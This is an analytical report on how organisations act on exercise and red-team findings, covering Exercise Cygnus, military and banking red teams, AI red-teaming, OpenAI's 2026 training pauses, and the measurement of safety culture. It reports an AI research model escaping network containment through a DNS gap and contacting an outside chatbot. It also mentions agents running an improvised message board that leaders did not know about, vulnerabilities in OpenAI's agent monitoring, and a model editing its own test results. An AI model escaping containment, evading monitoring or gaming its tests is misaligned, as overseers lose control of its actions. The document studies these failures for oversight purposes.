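The evidence from Britain is more precise because officials kept a list of lessons. In October 2016, the UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which identified 22 lessons. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), 14 of the 22 were still incomplete in the UK in June 2020, well after the 2018 deadline. Scotland had done better, with eight of the 22 incomplete when Covid-19 struck.

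These counts give every lesson equal weight, but the unfinished ones included some of the most serious. By January 2020, officials in England had completed a draft bill and some of the work on managing a large number of deaths. They had not finished planning how hospitals and social care would cope with a surge of patients, or reviewing the 2011 national pandemic strategy. Previous exercises had repeatedly identified social care as a problem. In Scotland, the unfinished work included checking that protective equipment fitted the people who would wear it.

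Many officials blamed the delays on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Scotland's pandemic flu board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Northern Ireland paused its work throughout 2019. The Welsh board seems to have waited for the UK government to update the 2011 strategy, so one overdue action held up others.

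The UK Covid-19 Inquiry did not accept Yellowhammer as a full explanation, because the work was going to miss its deadline anyway. At least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities, so a timetable that assumed no interruptions was unrealistic. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, partly because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy and had built up stocks of critical medicines. The extra staff and medicines were useful, but they did not replace a plan for care homes.

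The Inquiry also found causes less specific to British politics. Governments set up processes for solving problems instead of solving them, and officials used jargon and euphemisms that hid unfinished tasks. Knowledge was lost when people changed jobs. Governments also published too little about the exercises for outsiders to notice that the work had stalled. Any of these could happen at a fast-growing AI company, where the engineer responsible for a repair may move to another product within a few months.

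The clearest warning was that exercises held between 2003 and 2016 frequently raised the same problems with testing, contact tracing, isolating people, border controls, and the capacity of hospitals and social care. An official who read only the latest exercise's report might have thought each problem was new. The health department had paused its work on quarantine while deciding which tasks to prioritize, and the work was still paused in 2020.

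The Inquiry concluded that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if governments had acted on past exercises and had a better system for overseeing them. That is very plausible for protective equipment and social care, where the exercises had identified specific shortages, but there is no comparison group to test it against. Completing all 22 Cygnus lessons would also have left a large gap, because Cygnus was an influenza exercise and the government virtually abandoned its influenza strategy when Covid-19 arrived. A company can likewise fix every problem found in its exercises and still be unprepared for a threat it never rehearsed.

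To prevent a repeat, the Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan that sets out specific steps and who will take each one. It also recommended that, at least every three years, they hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise and report to their legislatures on what they have done. These rules would make unfinished work much easier to see. They do not require anyone to retest individual repairs, though organizers could do so by deliberately including earlier failures in the next national exercise. Three years between exercises would be far too long for an AI company, which may replace its models several times in that period.

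The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also intends to monitor what happens to its recommendations, according to its *Report and Recommendations In Brief*. Someone outside government would then be responsible for noticing if the work stops.

### When testers keep finding the same faults

Pam and Cygnus are famous because disasters followed them, so generalizing from them may overstate how often organizations ignore what they learn. When a timely repair prevents a disaster, there is no public inquiry to draw attention to it. Programmes that test many systems year after year provide more representative evidence, and they also show that findings often go unrepaired.

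The US Department of Defense regularly has red teams attack its own weapons and networks. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a weapons programme that had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. The testers used the same weaknesses to take control of the system again. Programme officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place because of a contractor's error. This was one programme, so its repair rate should not be taken as typical. But in 2020 the department's inspector general, following up an earlier audit, found that parts of the department did not consistently repair the weaknesses that red teams had found, or even list the unrepaired ones in their plans for later action.

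The Pentagon's own test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, gave a more mixed account in its annual report for the 2014 fiscal year. Nearly every weapons programme that had a cybersecurity test that year showed significant vulnerabilities, including outdated and unpatched software. But the office reported that managers had worked on problems from earlier years and that many of the weaknesses were new. A programme can therefore fail its test every year even if it repairs everything the testers find. Evaluators need a record of individual faults to tell it apart from a programme that repairs nothing.

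Since 2014, testers in the Bank of England's CBEST programme have imitated real attackers and tried to break into the live systems of banks and other financial firms. Each firm then agrees a repair plan with its regulator. But the Bank's reviews of the results have reported much the same weaknesses from one year to the next, such as poor control of passwords and access, badly configured systems and slow detection of intruders.

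The reviews combine different firms each year, so repeated findings don't show that firms ignore their results. Even if every firm repaired everything after its own test, the next group could still have weak passwords. The repetition suggests that firms learn little from one another's tests. To find out whether they learn from their own tests, the Bank would have to compare the same firm's results from one test to the next, as the American auditors did with the weapons programme.

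### Whether AI red-teaming is "security theater"

In 2024, governments and companies were promoting red-teaming as one of the main ways to make AI models safe. That year, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed published exercises and found that they differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions followed. They concluded that red-teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

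The most important part of this criticism was the lack of agreement about what should follow an exercise. If nobody has decided who must act on the results, the findings may end up in a report that no engineer reads. But Feffer and colleagues worked from public documents and accepted that companies might be using red-teaming effectively in private. Their review showed only that outsiders could not tell whether companies made repairs.

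In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft recommended "break-fix" cycles, in which testers attack a product, engineers repair it and the testers attack again. They acknowledged that this work never ends. In principle, the second attack checks whether the repairs worked. However, the paper's case studies did not show what share of findings Microsoft had repaired.

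Later in 2025, OpenAI reported that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That makes the testing hard to dismiss as just for show, although companies are more likely to publicize quick repairs than slow ones.

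Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI lagged far behind software security in handling reports of flaws found by people outside the companies. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass reports to every company that a flaw affects. The last proposal matters for measuring repair because an attack that works on one model often works on others. If five companies have the same weakness and one repairs it, that company can close its action while the other four remain vulnerable.

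*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It ranked specifications for rigorous red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. For importance, it ranked better sharing of incidents and security lessons second and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits and could profit if others follow this advice. The paper disclosed the conflict, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for signs of bias. Even with some discount for this conflict, the rankings suggest that the field still lacked the common standards that Feffer and colleagues had found missing two years earlier.

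Outside testers have gained deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week review by the evaluation group METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that it did not monitor every training run in which models used tools, and it then required monitoring for all such reinforcement learning runs on its more capable models. OpenAI has since said it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters noted in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) that METR had not evaluated this claim, so the repairs still needed an outside retest.

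Some red-team exercises have clearly led to repairs, so the general claim that these exercises are just for show is much harder to defend than it was in 2024. But companies and testers chose which cases to publish, so nobody can use those cases to estimate how many severe findings remain open, the figure most likely to reveal whether an exercise was for show.

### OpenAI's August red-teaming and the September escape

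Two pauses at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it is to judge repairs even when a company publishes a good deal about them. Right after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then checked each type of work before letting it resume. In August, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, during which it strengthened its research environments, red-teamed them and expanded its monitoring. It designed the new network controls so that no single compromise would open a path to the internet.

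On September 20, a research model got past OpenAI's network restrictions through a DNS gap, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) attributed to a configuration error. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. Work resumed on October 1, though TechSpot reported that OpenAI would replace the escaped model's run with a new one.

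The escape proves that a usable gap existed five weeks after the August announcement, but the red team may still have done good work, because the gap could have remained or appeared for several reasons.

| What may have happened | Record that would show it | What OpenAI would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| The red team never tested DNS | List of the routes it tried | Test a wider range of routes |
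| The red team tested DNS but missed the gap | Notes from the tests | Use more attempts or different testers |
| The red team found the gap, but nobody closed it in time | List of corrective actions | Enforce deadlines for severe findings |
| A later change opened or reopened the gap | Configuration history and retest results | Retest after every network change |

OpenAI's August statement lists types of improvement rather than individual findings, so it does not show which of these happened. A repair may have been unfinished, because the company wrote at the time that it had only started to implement some of its new requirements and that a significant number of workloads still had to be moved to the stronger environments.

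Some parts of the August programme also seem to have worked better than others. The network controls and automatic shutdown failed in September, but monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, compared with eight days in the Hugging Face breach. The expansion of monitoring in August is a likely reason for the improvement. But this compares only two incidents, and the September one, in which a supposedly offline run reached an outside chatbot, may have been easier to detect. Judging the August work as a whole would hide the difference between monitoring and containment.

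No one can isolate the effect of the red-teaming either, because OpenAI rebuilt its environments, tested them, added monitors and slowed its training in the same few weeks. Even if September had passed without an escape, any of these measures, or luck, could have been the reason.

The causes of the pauses are just as hard to establish. OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had also concluded that its unreleased Astra model might be capable of critical cyberattacks, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that point. The August pause therefore should not count as a decision that an exercise changed, and neither should the September pause, which followed a real escape.

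*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. An evaluator should record a delay like this, but to credit a particular exercise with it, they would need the release plan from before the exercise and a note of which result changed that plan.

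OpenAI made further changes after the second pause. In November, it reported that it trained its most advanced models without a live internet connection. It also had its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break out of their restricted environments or contact other isolated agents. The company acknowledged that these safeguards could not guarantee containment of a more capable model, 凤凰网 reported. Control Room, its central stopping system, looks like a repair for the automatic shutdown that failed in September, but OpenAI presents it as a response to its models' growing power in general.

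The most useful feature of the September response was the rule that work would resume only after more red-teaming, because the retest could otherwise easily have been postponed. A clean retest is more reassuring when the red team is more likely to find any gap that exists. Suppose there is an even chance that a serious gap remains. If the red team finds such gaps 80 per cent of the time, a clean retest lowers the chance to 17 per cent (0.1 / 0.6). If it finds them only 30 per cent of the time, the chance is still 41 per cent (0.35 / 0.85).

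A company can estimate this detection rate by planting gaps in a copy of its research environment without telling the red team where they are. If the team finds eight of 10, its true rate for gaps of that kind could be between about 44 and 97 per cent. The rate for real gaps is probably lower, because engineers can plant only the kinds of gap they have thought of. Gaps from past incidents are therefore especially worth including, and OpenAI could start with the DNS error from September.

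## Testing a safety culture programme

A company can plant gaps to see how many its red team finds, but it also depends on ordinary staff to report problems they happen to notice. The leaders who handled the security incident at OpenAI in July 2026 had not heard about the agents' improvised message board. A safety culture programme is meant to get such information to people who can act on it, usually through training, talks and visible support from senior leaders. Companies often judge these programmes by surveying their staff, which has some of the same weaknesses as asking participants to rate a drill.

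### Culture, climate and what a survey measures

Safety culture is the shared values, habits and expectations that shape how people treat safety, especially when it conflicts with speed or cost. Researchers cannot observe all of this directly, so they usually measure safety climate, which is employees' perceptions of their organization's safety policies, procedures and practices. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, define safety climate as the degree to which employees believe that safety is a true priority. They wrote that people hoped climate scores would give early warning of failures, but that researchers had struggled for 25 years to link the scores to safety performance.

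In a climate survey, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "My manager would delay a launch to resolve a safety concern", often on a scale from 1 to 5. The evaluator averages each person's answers, then averages the scores of everyone on a team. The team's score means little if teammates disagree. For example, if half of a team scores 5 and the other half scores 1, the average is 3, which reflects neither group's view.

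*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) compared 29 questionnaires with the definition above and found that many included questions about how dangerous the job was. Those questions don't measure climate, because a job such as offshore drilling is dangerous even when the employer is careful. An AI company would make the same mistake if it asked staff whether its models could cause serious harm, because the answers would reflect their views of the technology rather than of how the company handles risk.

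### How well climate scores predict injuries

Two meta-analyses show how closely climate scores correlate with behaviour and injuries. The first four rows of the table come from *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), and the last two from Beus and colleagues. Both teams adjusted their figures for random error in the questionnaires. A negative correlation means better climate scores go with fewer injuries.

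| What the researchers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Individuals' climate scores and safety behaviour | 0.49 |
| Groups' climate scores and safety behaviour | 0.51 |
| Individuals' climate scores and accidents or injuries | −0.14 |
| Groups' climate scores and accidents or injuries | −0.39 |
| Groups' climate scores and later injuries | −0.24 |
| Past injuries and groups' climate scores | −0.29 |

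The correlation of 0.49 may be inflated, because 92 per cent of the outcomes in the individual-level studies came from employees' own reports. Someone who likes the company may rate both its safety policies and their own behaviour highly on the same questionnaire. The group figure for injuries is more convincing, because nearly two-thirds of the group-level outcomes came from records or outside observers. When Christian and colleagues looked only at groups with medical or official injury records, the correlation was −0.42, which flattering self-reports can't explain.

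The direction of causation is harder to establish. People who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably rate their workplace as less safe, so a study that compares this month's climate scores with last year's injuries may be measuring how injuries affect opinions. Beus and colleagues therefore separated studies that looked forward, from climate scores to later injuries, from those that looked back. The backward correlation was slightly stronger, and they concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. A 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found the opposite (−0.33 looking forward and −0.22 looking back), but it mixed individual and group scores. The newer analysis doesn't settle the question either, because its 95 per cent confidence intervals before adjustment overlap almost completely (−0.37 to −0.07 looking forward and −0.41 to −0.10 looking back).

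A company that wants early warning needs the forward correlation, between climate scores and later injuries. It is −0.24, which means that climate scores account for about 6 per cent of the variance in later injuries. A prediction that a team with an above-average climate score will have fewer injuries than average would be right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a similar prediction from enjoyment ratings. The correlation was weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because the climate or the work had changed in the meantime.

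Questions about managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries more consistently than any other kind, with a correlation of −0.30. A company that can ask only a few questions should therefore ask about managers. But even a strong correlation with later injuries would not prove that raising the score prevents them. A well-run team may have high scores and few injuries because it has enough staff and good equipment, which a culture programme would not change.

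### Why more reports can be good news

Injury records also have a weakness, because they include only the injuries people report. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit suggesting that employees did not report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. A team might therefore record few injuries because its members are afraid of their manager.

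The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson encountered this problem while studying drug errors in hospitals. She expected nursing units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, across eight units, detected error rates were instead higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

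Edmondson then asked a second researcher to interview and observe the staff, without revealing the error rates or the hypothesis. Where staff reported errors most often, in two of the eight units, nurses regarded errors as an ordinary part of the job and routinely wrote them down, without fear of telling their manager. Elsewhere, a nurse who had made an error recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on both the number of errors and people's willingness to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more.

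This explanation is much more credible because the second researcher, who interviewed the nurses, did not know the error rates and so could not have steered their answers towards it. But the study covered only eight units, and nobody had a complete count of the errors each one made. The better-led units might also have treated sicker patients who needed more drugs. The study is good evidence that a count of reports is ambiguous, but weaker evidence that well-led units make no more mistakes than others.

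Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that these differences arose within small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and varied between units of the same hospital. A company-wide average could therefore hide a team whose manager punishes people for reporting bad news. Evaluators should measure reporting team by team and, if they can, randomly assign teams to a culture programme.

### Planting problems to measure reporting

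Suppose an AI company runs a programme to encourage staff to speak up, and reports of odd model behaviour rise from 12 a quarter to 30. Its models may be behaving worse, or its staff may be reporting more of what they see. The number of reports equals the number of real problems multiplied by the share that staff report, so the company can tell the two explanations apart if it can estimate that share.

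An organization can test a safety culture programme by planting problems. Each quarter, evaluators hide 30 harmless but realistic problems in the material that staff normally review, such as a log in which a model appears to edit its own test results. They then count how many of these problems staff report, counting each problem only once.

| | Before the programme | After the programme |
|---|---|---|
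| Reports of real problems | 12 | 30 |
| Planted problems that staff reported | 6 of 30 (20%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Estimated number of real problems | 12 / 0.20 = 60 | 30 / 0.60 = 50 |

Reports have more than doubled, although the estimated number of real problems has fallen slightly. The rise in reporting is fairly secure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 17 to 63 percentage points. The fall in real problems is much less certain, because the uncertainty in the reporting rates alone means there could have been anywhere from about 31 to 156 before the programme and from 39 to 74 after it.

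These estimates also assume that planted problems are as easy to notice and as awkward to report as real ones. They are probably easier to notice, because someone designed them to be found. If staff are twice as likely to report a planted problem as a real one, the true totals are 120 and 100 instead of 60 and 50. The comparison between the two quarters would still hold as long as the bias stayed the same.

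People may report more problems because they have become better at spotting them, not because they are more willing to speak up. To measure willingness, evaluators could plant the same kinds of problem in the work of junior engineers and senior leaders, assigning the problems at random. If staff report 70 per cent of the problems in junior engineers' work but 40 per cent of those in leaders' work, the 30-point gap is probably due to reluctance to challenge someone powerful. A programme that reduces fear should narrow the gap.

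The company would need about 42 planted problems of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that large, and many more to show that the gap had narrowed. The people whose work contains the planted problems should agree to this beforehand. Evaluators should reveal each problem soon after someone reports it, so that no one gets blamed for an invented fault.

### Michigan and Matching Michigan

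Even a good measure of reporting can't establish whether the programme caused a change. Two hospital programmes with nearly the same content show how easily a general improvement can be mistaken for a programme's effect.

In 2004, intensive care units in Michigan began a campaign against bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes five procedures for staff to follow, including washing their hands and removing catheters patients no longer needed. Units used a checklist and a cart stocked with supplies. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in an emergency, and received regular figures on their unit's infections. Each unit also ran a programme to improve its safety culture.

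Across 103 units, the average infection rate fell by 82 per cent within 18 months, from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The estimated reduction was 66 per cent in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

The study had no control group because every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Forty-eight units also supplied no baseline figures, 40 of them because they had started the campaign immediately. However, infections fell further, by 85 per cent, in the 53 units that reported continuously from the baseline, so missing data are unlikely to explain the improvement.

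Later research supports a real effect. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomized trial in which hospitals outside Michigan that used the programme improved faster than the general trend. It also cites a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region, which found that deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan but found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days.

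Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts of the campaign separately, so how much the culture programme contributed is unknown. At least one other change did not require staff to feel freer to speak up. At the start, only 19 per cent of the hospitals included chlorhexidine, a recommended disinfectant, in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives, and six weeks later 64 per cent stocked it on the carts.

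England tried to repeat Michigan's success between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan. More than 200 intensive care units joined in four successive groups. In a simple before-and-after comparison, infections in adult units fell by 60 per cent, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, and the final rate of 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days was almost the same as Michigan's.

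Units joined the programme at different times, and those still waiting to join were reducing their infections as fast as those already in it. So were parts of the hospitals outside intensive care, which the programme did not target. Something other than the programme was evidently bringing infections down across the health service. The government had been promoting much the same procedures since 2007, so English staff already knew most of what the programme taught.

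Matching Michigan may still have had some effect that this comparison missed. Waiting units knew their turn was coming, and some may have started early. But Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing intensive care units, including 17 that took part, and their observations suggest the effect was modest. Of those 17, one transformed its practices and culture, five stepped up work they were already doing, and 11 changed little.

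The researchers think the way the programme was run explains part of the difference from Michigan. Michigan's units held frequent conference calls and met every six months, and they came to see themselves as a community with a shared goal. English units attended two training events, but few joined the calls and online sessions that followed. Some of their staff saw the programme as one more government order and suspected that officials would use the infection figures to shame them. A company's staff might feel the same about a culture programme announced by email from the chief executive's office.

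Such suspicion could also distort the figures, because the units counted their own infections. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) found that hospitals collected and interpreted the data so inconsistently that comparisons between them were unreliable. It advised policymakers to be cautious about attaching rewards or penalties to the results.

AI companies should expect strong background trends too. After a widely publicized incident, employees may become readier to report odd behaviour whether or not their employer has a culture programme. Suppose the share of planted problems reported rises from 40 to 65 per cent in teams with the programme, and from 40 to 58 per cent in teams still waiting for it. The programme's estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 7 percentage points. Without the waiting teams for comparison, the company would have credited the programme with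 the full 25-point rise.

Evaluators can also track something the programme does not target, as in the English comparison with infections outside intensive care. If the programme is about reporting model behaviour, they could also plant a few ordinary security problems, such as a visitor's badge that still works after its expiry date. An equal rise in both kinds of report would suggest a general trend, although a good programme might make people more willing to report everything.

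### Changing attitudes without changing behaviour

Culture programmes often aim to change attitudes first, assuming that behaviour will follow. In *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (2019), Chang, Milkman and colleagues tested that assumption in a field experiment with 3,016 employees of a global organization. Some took a one-hour online course on bias, while a control group took a placebo course. The researchers measured the employees' attitudes towards women and tracked their decisions at work for up to 20 weeks.

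They found evidence that attitudes had changed, but only limited changes in behaviour. According to a summary by the Institute for Gender and the Economy, a research centre at the University of Toronto, employees who had been less supportive of women expressed better attitudes after the course but behaved no differently. Those who were already supportive, such as women in the United States, started to act more inclusively. An attitude survey would therefore have shown progress among employees whose behaviour had not changed.

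A safety programme could easily fail in the same way, although an hour of online training is a weak test of what a long programme led by managers could do, and treating women fairly differs from reporting a dangerous model. Researchers who already worried about safety might raise more concerns, while a manager who resents delays learns which survey answers are expected. A company should survey everyone before the programme, then compare how people with high and low initial scores later behave.

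The experiment's design is also worth copying. The control group takes a placebo course, so both groups spend an hour away from work and know that someone is paying attention to them. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the training's content.

### Measuring what happens to a concern

Staff at an AI company who raise a concern need someone to respond to it, sometimes by delaying a launch, and they need to be no worse off for raising it. A programme that increases reporting without meeting these needs may do harm, because staff will learn that speaking up is pointless or risky.

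The company can measure response times with the problems it has already planted. The response time runs from when an employee reports a problem to when someone with the authority to act gives a reasoned answer. An automatic acknowledgement doesn't count, and reports that never get an answer stay in the results as failures. The people handling reports should not know which problems are planted, or they may answer those first.

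Launch delays are harder to interpret. A company that never delays a launch may have had no serious concerns, or may have ignored those it had. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that staff concerns can hold up a release there, but one case does not show how often comparable concerns made no difference.

A company could remove any sign of what happened next from a year's concerns, then ask independent reviewers which ones justified delaying a launch. The reviewers should judge each concern on what people knew at the time. If they decide that 10 of 40 concerns justified a delay, and the company delayed four of those 10 launches, its delay rate for justified concerns is 40 per cent. If it also delayed launches for 12 of the other 30 concerns, the same 40 per cent, its decisions had little to do with how serious the concerns were.

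Retaliation is the most sensitive of these outcomes, and data on it are usually sparse. Someone outside the managers' chain of command could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns with those of colleagues in the same role who had similar performance ratings. The ratings need to predate the concerns because managers may mark people down after they speak up.

Suppose 20 people raised serious concerns last year, and 10 per cent of comparable staff normally leave within a year. The company would expect two of the 20 to leave. Five departures would be worrying, because chance alone would produce at least that many only about 4 per cent of the time. Four departures would be double the normal rate, but chance would produce at least that many about 13 per cent of the time. A mid-sized company can therefore detect only severe retaliation from departures alone, so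 it should also ask each person what happened to them. Some may have left because nobody acted on their concern, not because they were punished.

### What surveys are good for

Records of concerns leave out everyone who was too frightened to raise one. Surveys can reach these people, which is the best reason to keep using them. A company could ask, "In the past three months, have you had a safety concern that you did not raise?" If 15 of 100 engineers answer yes, and nine of them say they feared their manager's reaction, the company has evidence that fear of managers is keeping some concerns out of its incident system.

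Surveys are also cheaper and quicker than testing reporting properly, which takes months and dozens of planted problems. A company can survey every team in a week and repeat the survey each quarter. A sudden fall in one team's score may reveal a bad manager before anyone gets hurt. Scores correlate weakly with later injuries, but well enough to help a company decide which teams to look at first.

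A rise in safety culture survey scores is far too weak to show that a programme worked. The programme may teach people what they are supposed to say, and managers whose bonuses depend on the score can press their staff for good answers. A year with few accidents can also raise scores, even if the company was only lucky, just as injuries seem to lower them. A company should therefore investigate a low score but not take a high one as proof of safety.

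Frank answers depend on anonymity, which is hard to guarantee in small teams. If only five people work for a manager, that manager may be able to guess who wrote what. An outside organization could collect the answers and give managers results only for groups of, say, eight or more. It could withhold the results for smaller teams, but tell a senior leader outside the team if a team's results looked alarming.

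## Judging what an AI company reports about its exercises

Outsiders rarely see a company's survey answers or drill logs. Auditors, regulators, customers and board members usually have to start from what the company publishes, which tends to describe effort, such as "we conduct regular exercises" or "we have updated our response plan".

A company's statements about its exercises can describe activities, documents or outcomes. An activity is something the company did, such as holding a drill. A document is something it wrote, such as a revised plan. An outcome is a change in how people or systems perform, such as a faster halt or a fault that stays repaired. Activities and documents are easy to check, and a company may need both to get better at stopping a dangerous run, but it can produce many of each without improving.

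### What the companies promise

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed three emergencies to prepare for: a pause in training because a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, a security incident involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a severe weakness in a released model. It added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios," but did not specify how often Anthropic would run them or set any test of readiness.

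Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 8, no longer contains the promise, so nobody can now use the policy to hold the company to the exercises. Anthropic may still run them, since it wrote that it wanted to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and would deal with legal requirements in separate documents.

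Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy relies mainly on documents. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its safeguards and how well they work. About once a year, it also pays an outside organization to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that every report came out on time without learning whether anyone at Anthropic can halt a model.

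In an October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of safety evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The delay was easier to spot, but the missing techniques mattered more because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both.

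Anthropic has also set a goal that is much closer to an outcome. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. By January 1, 2027, the method was supposed to match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that it met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

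The deadline and the comparison were both public months before the result, which is rare. The weak point is the standard for success, because Anthropic was to judge whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and two reviewers could easily disagree about that. The goal also concerns finding weaknesses, so meeting it would not show that Anthropic fixed them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, mostly describes documents and procedures. OpenAI maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff should judge an incident's severity and whom to notify. Response teams then investigate the cause and work on a lasting solution. Afterwards, the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", so the review after a real incident is optional. OpenAI names red-teaming as one way it checks its security controls, but does not commit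 to rehearsing the incident plan.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is built around safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. The company reviews one before it releases a model that has reached a critical level of capability. A safety case's value in an emergency depends on whether someone can act on it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. A drill would quickly show which body, if any, can do this.

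### What governments require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents based on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and has to cover the causes.

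The code also calls for a healthy risk culture. In one of its examples, staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. In another, staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on what they report. These signs are closer to outcomes than anything in the three companies' main policies. But they have the usual weaknesses of staff surveys and counts of reports, so a regulator should also ask what share of planted problems staff reported.

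California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the law's narrow definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal might well fall outside it.

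SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises four drills a year breaks the law if it holds three. In its official framework under SB 53, OpenAI writes that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed", a promise that would be almost impossible to break. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting a minimum number of drills, so that a company gained nothing by promising less.

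The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is newer and voluntary. President Trump published it on September 29, 2026, with the signatures of six US companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to its first deadlines in December. Each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

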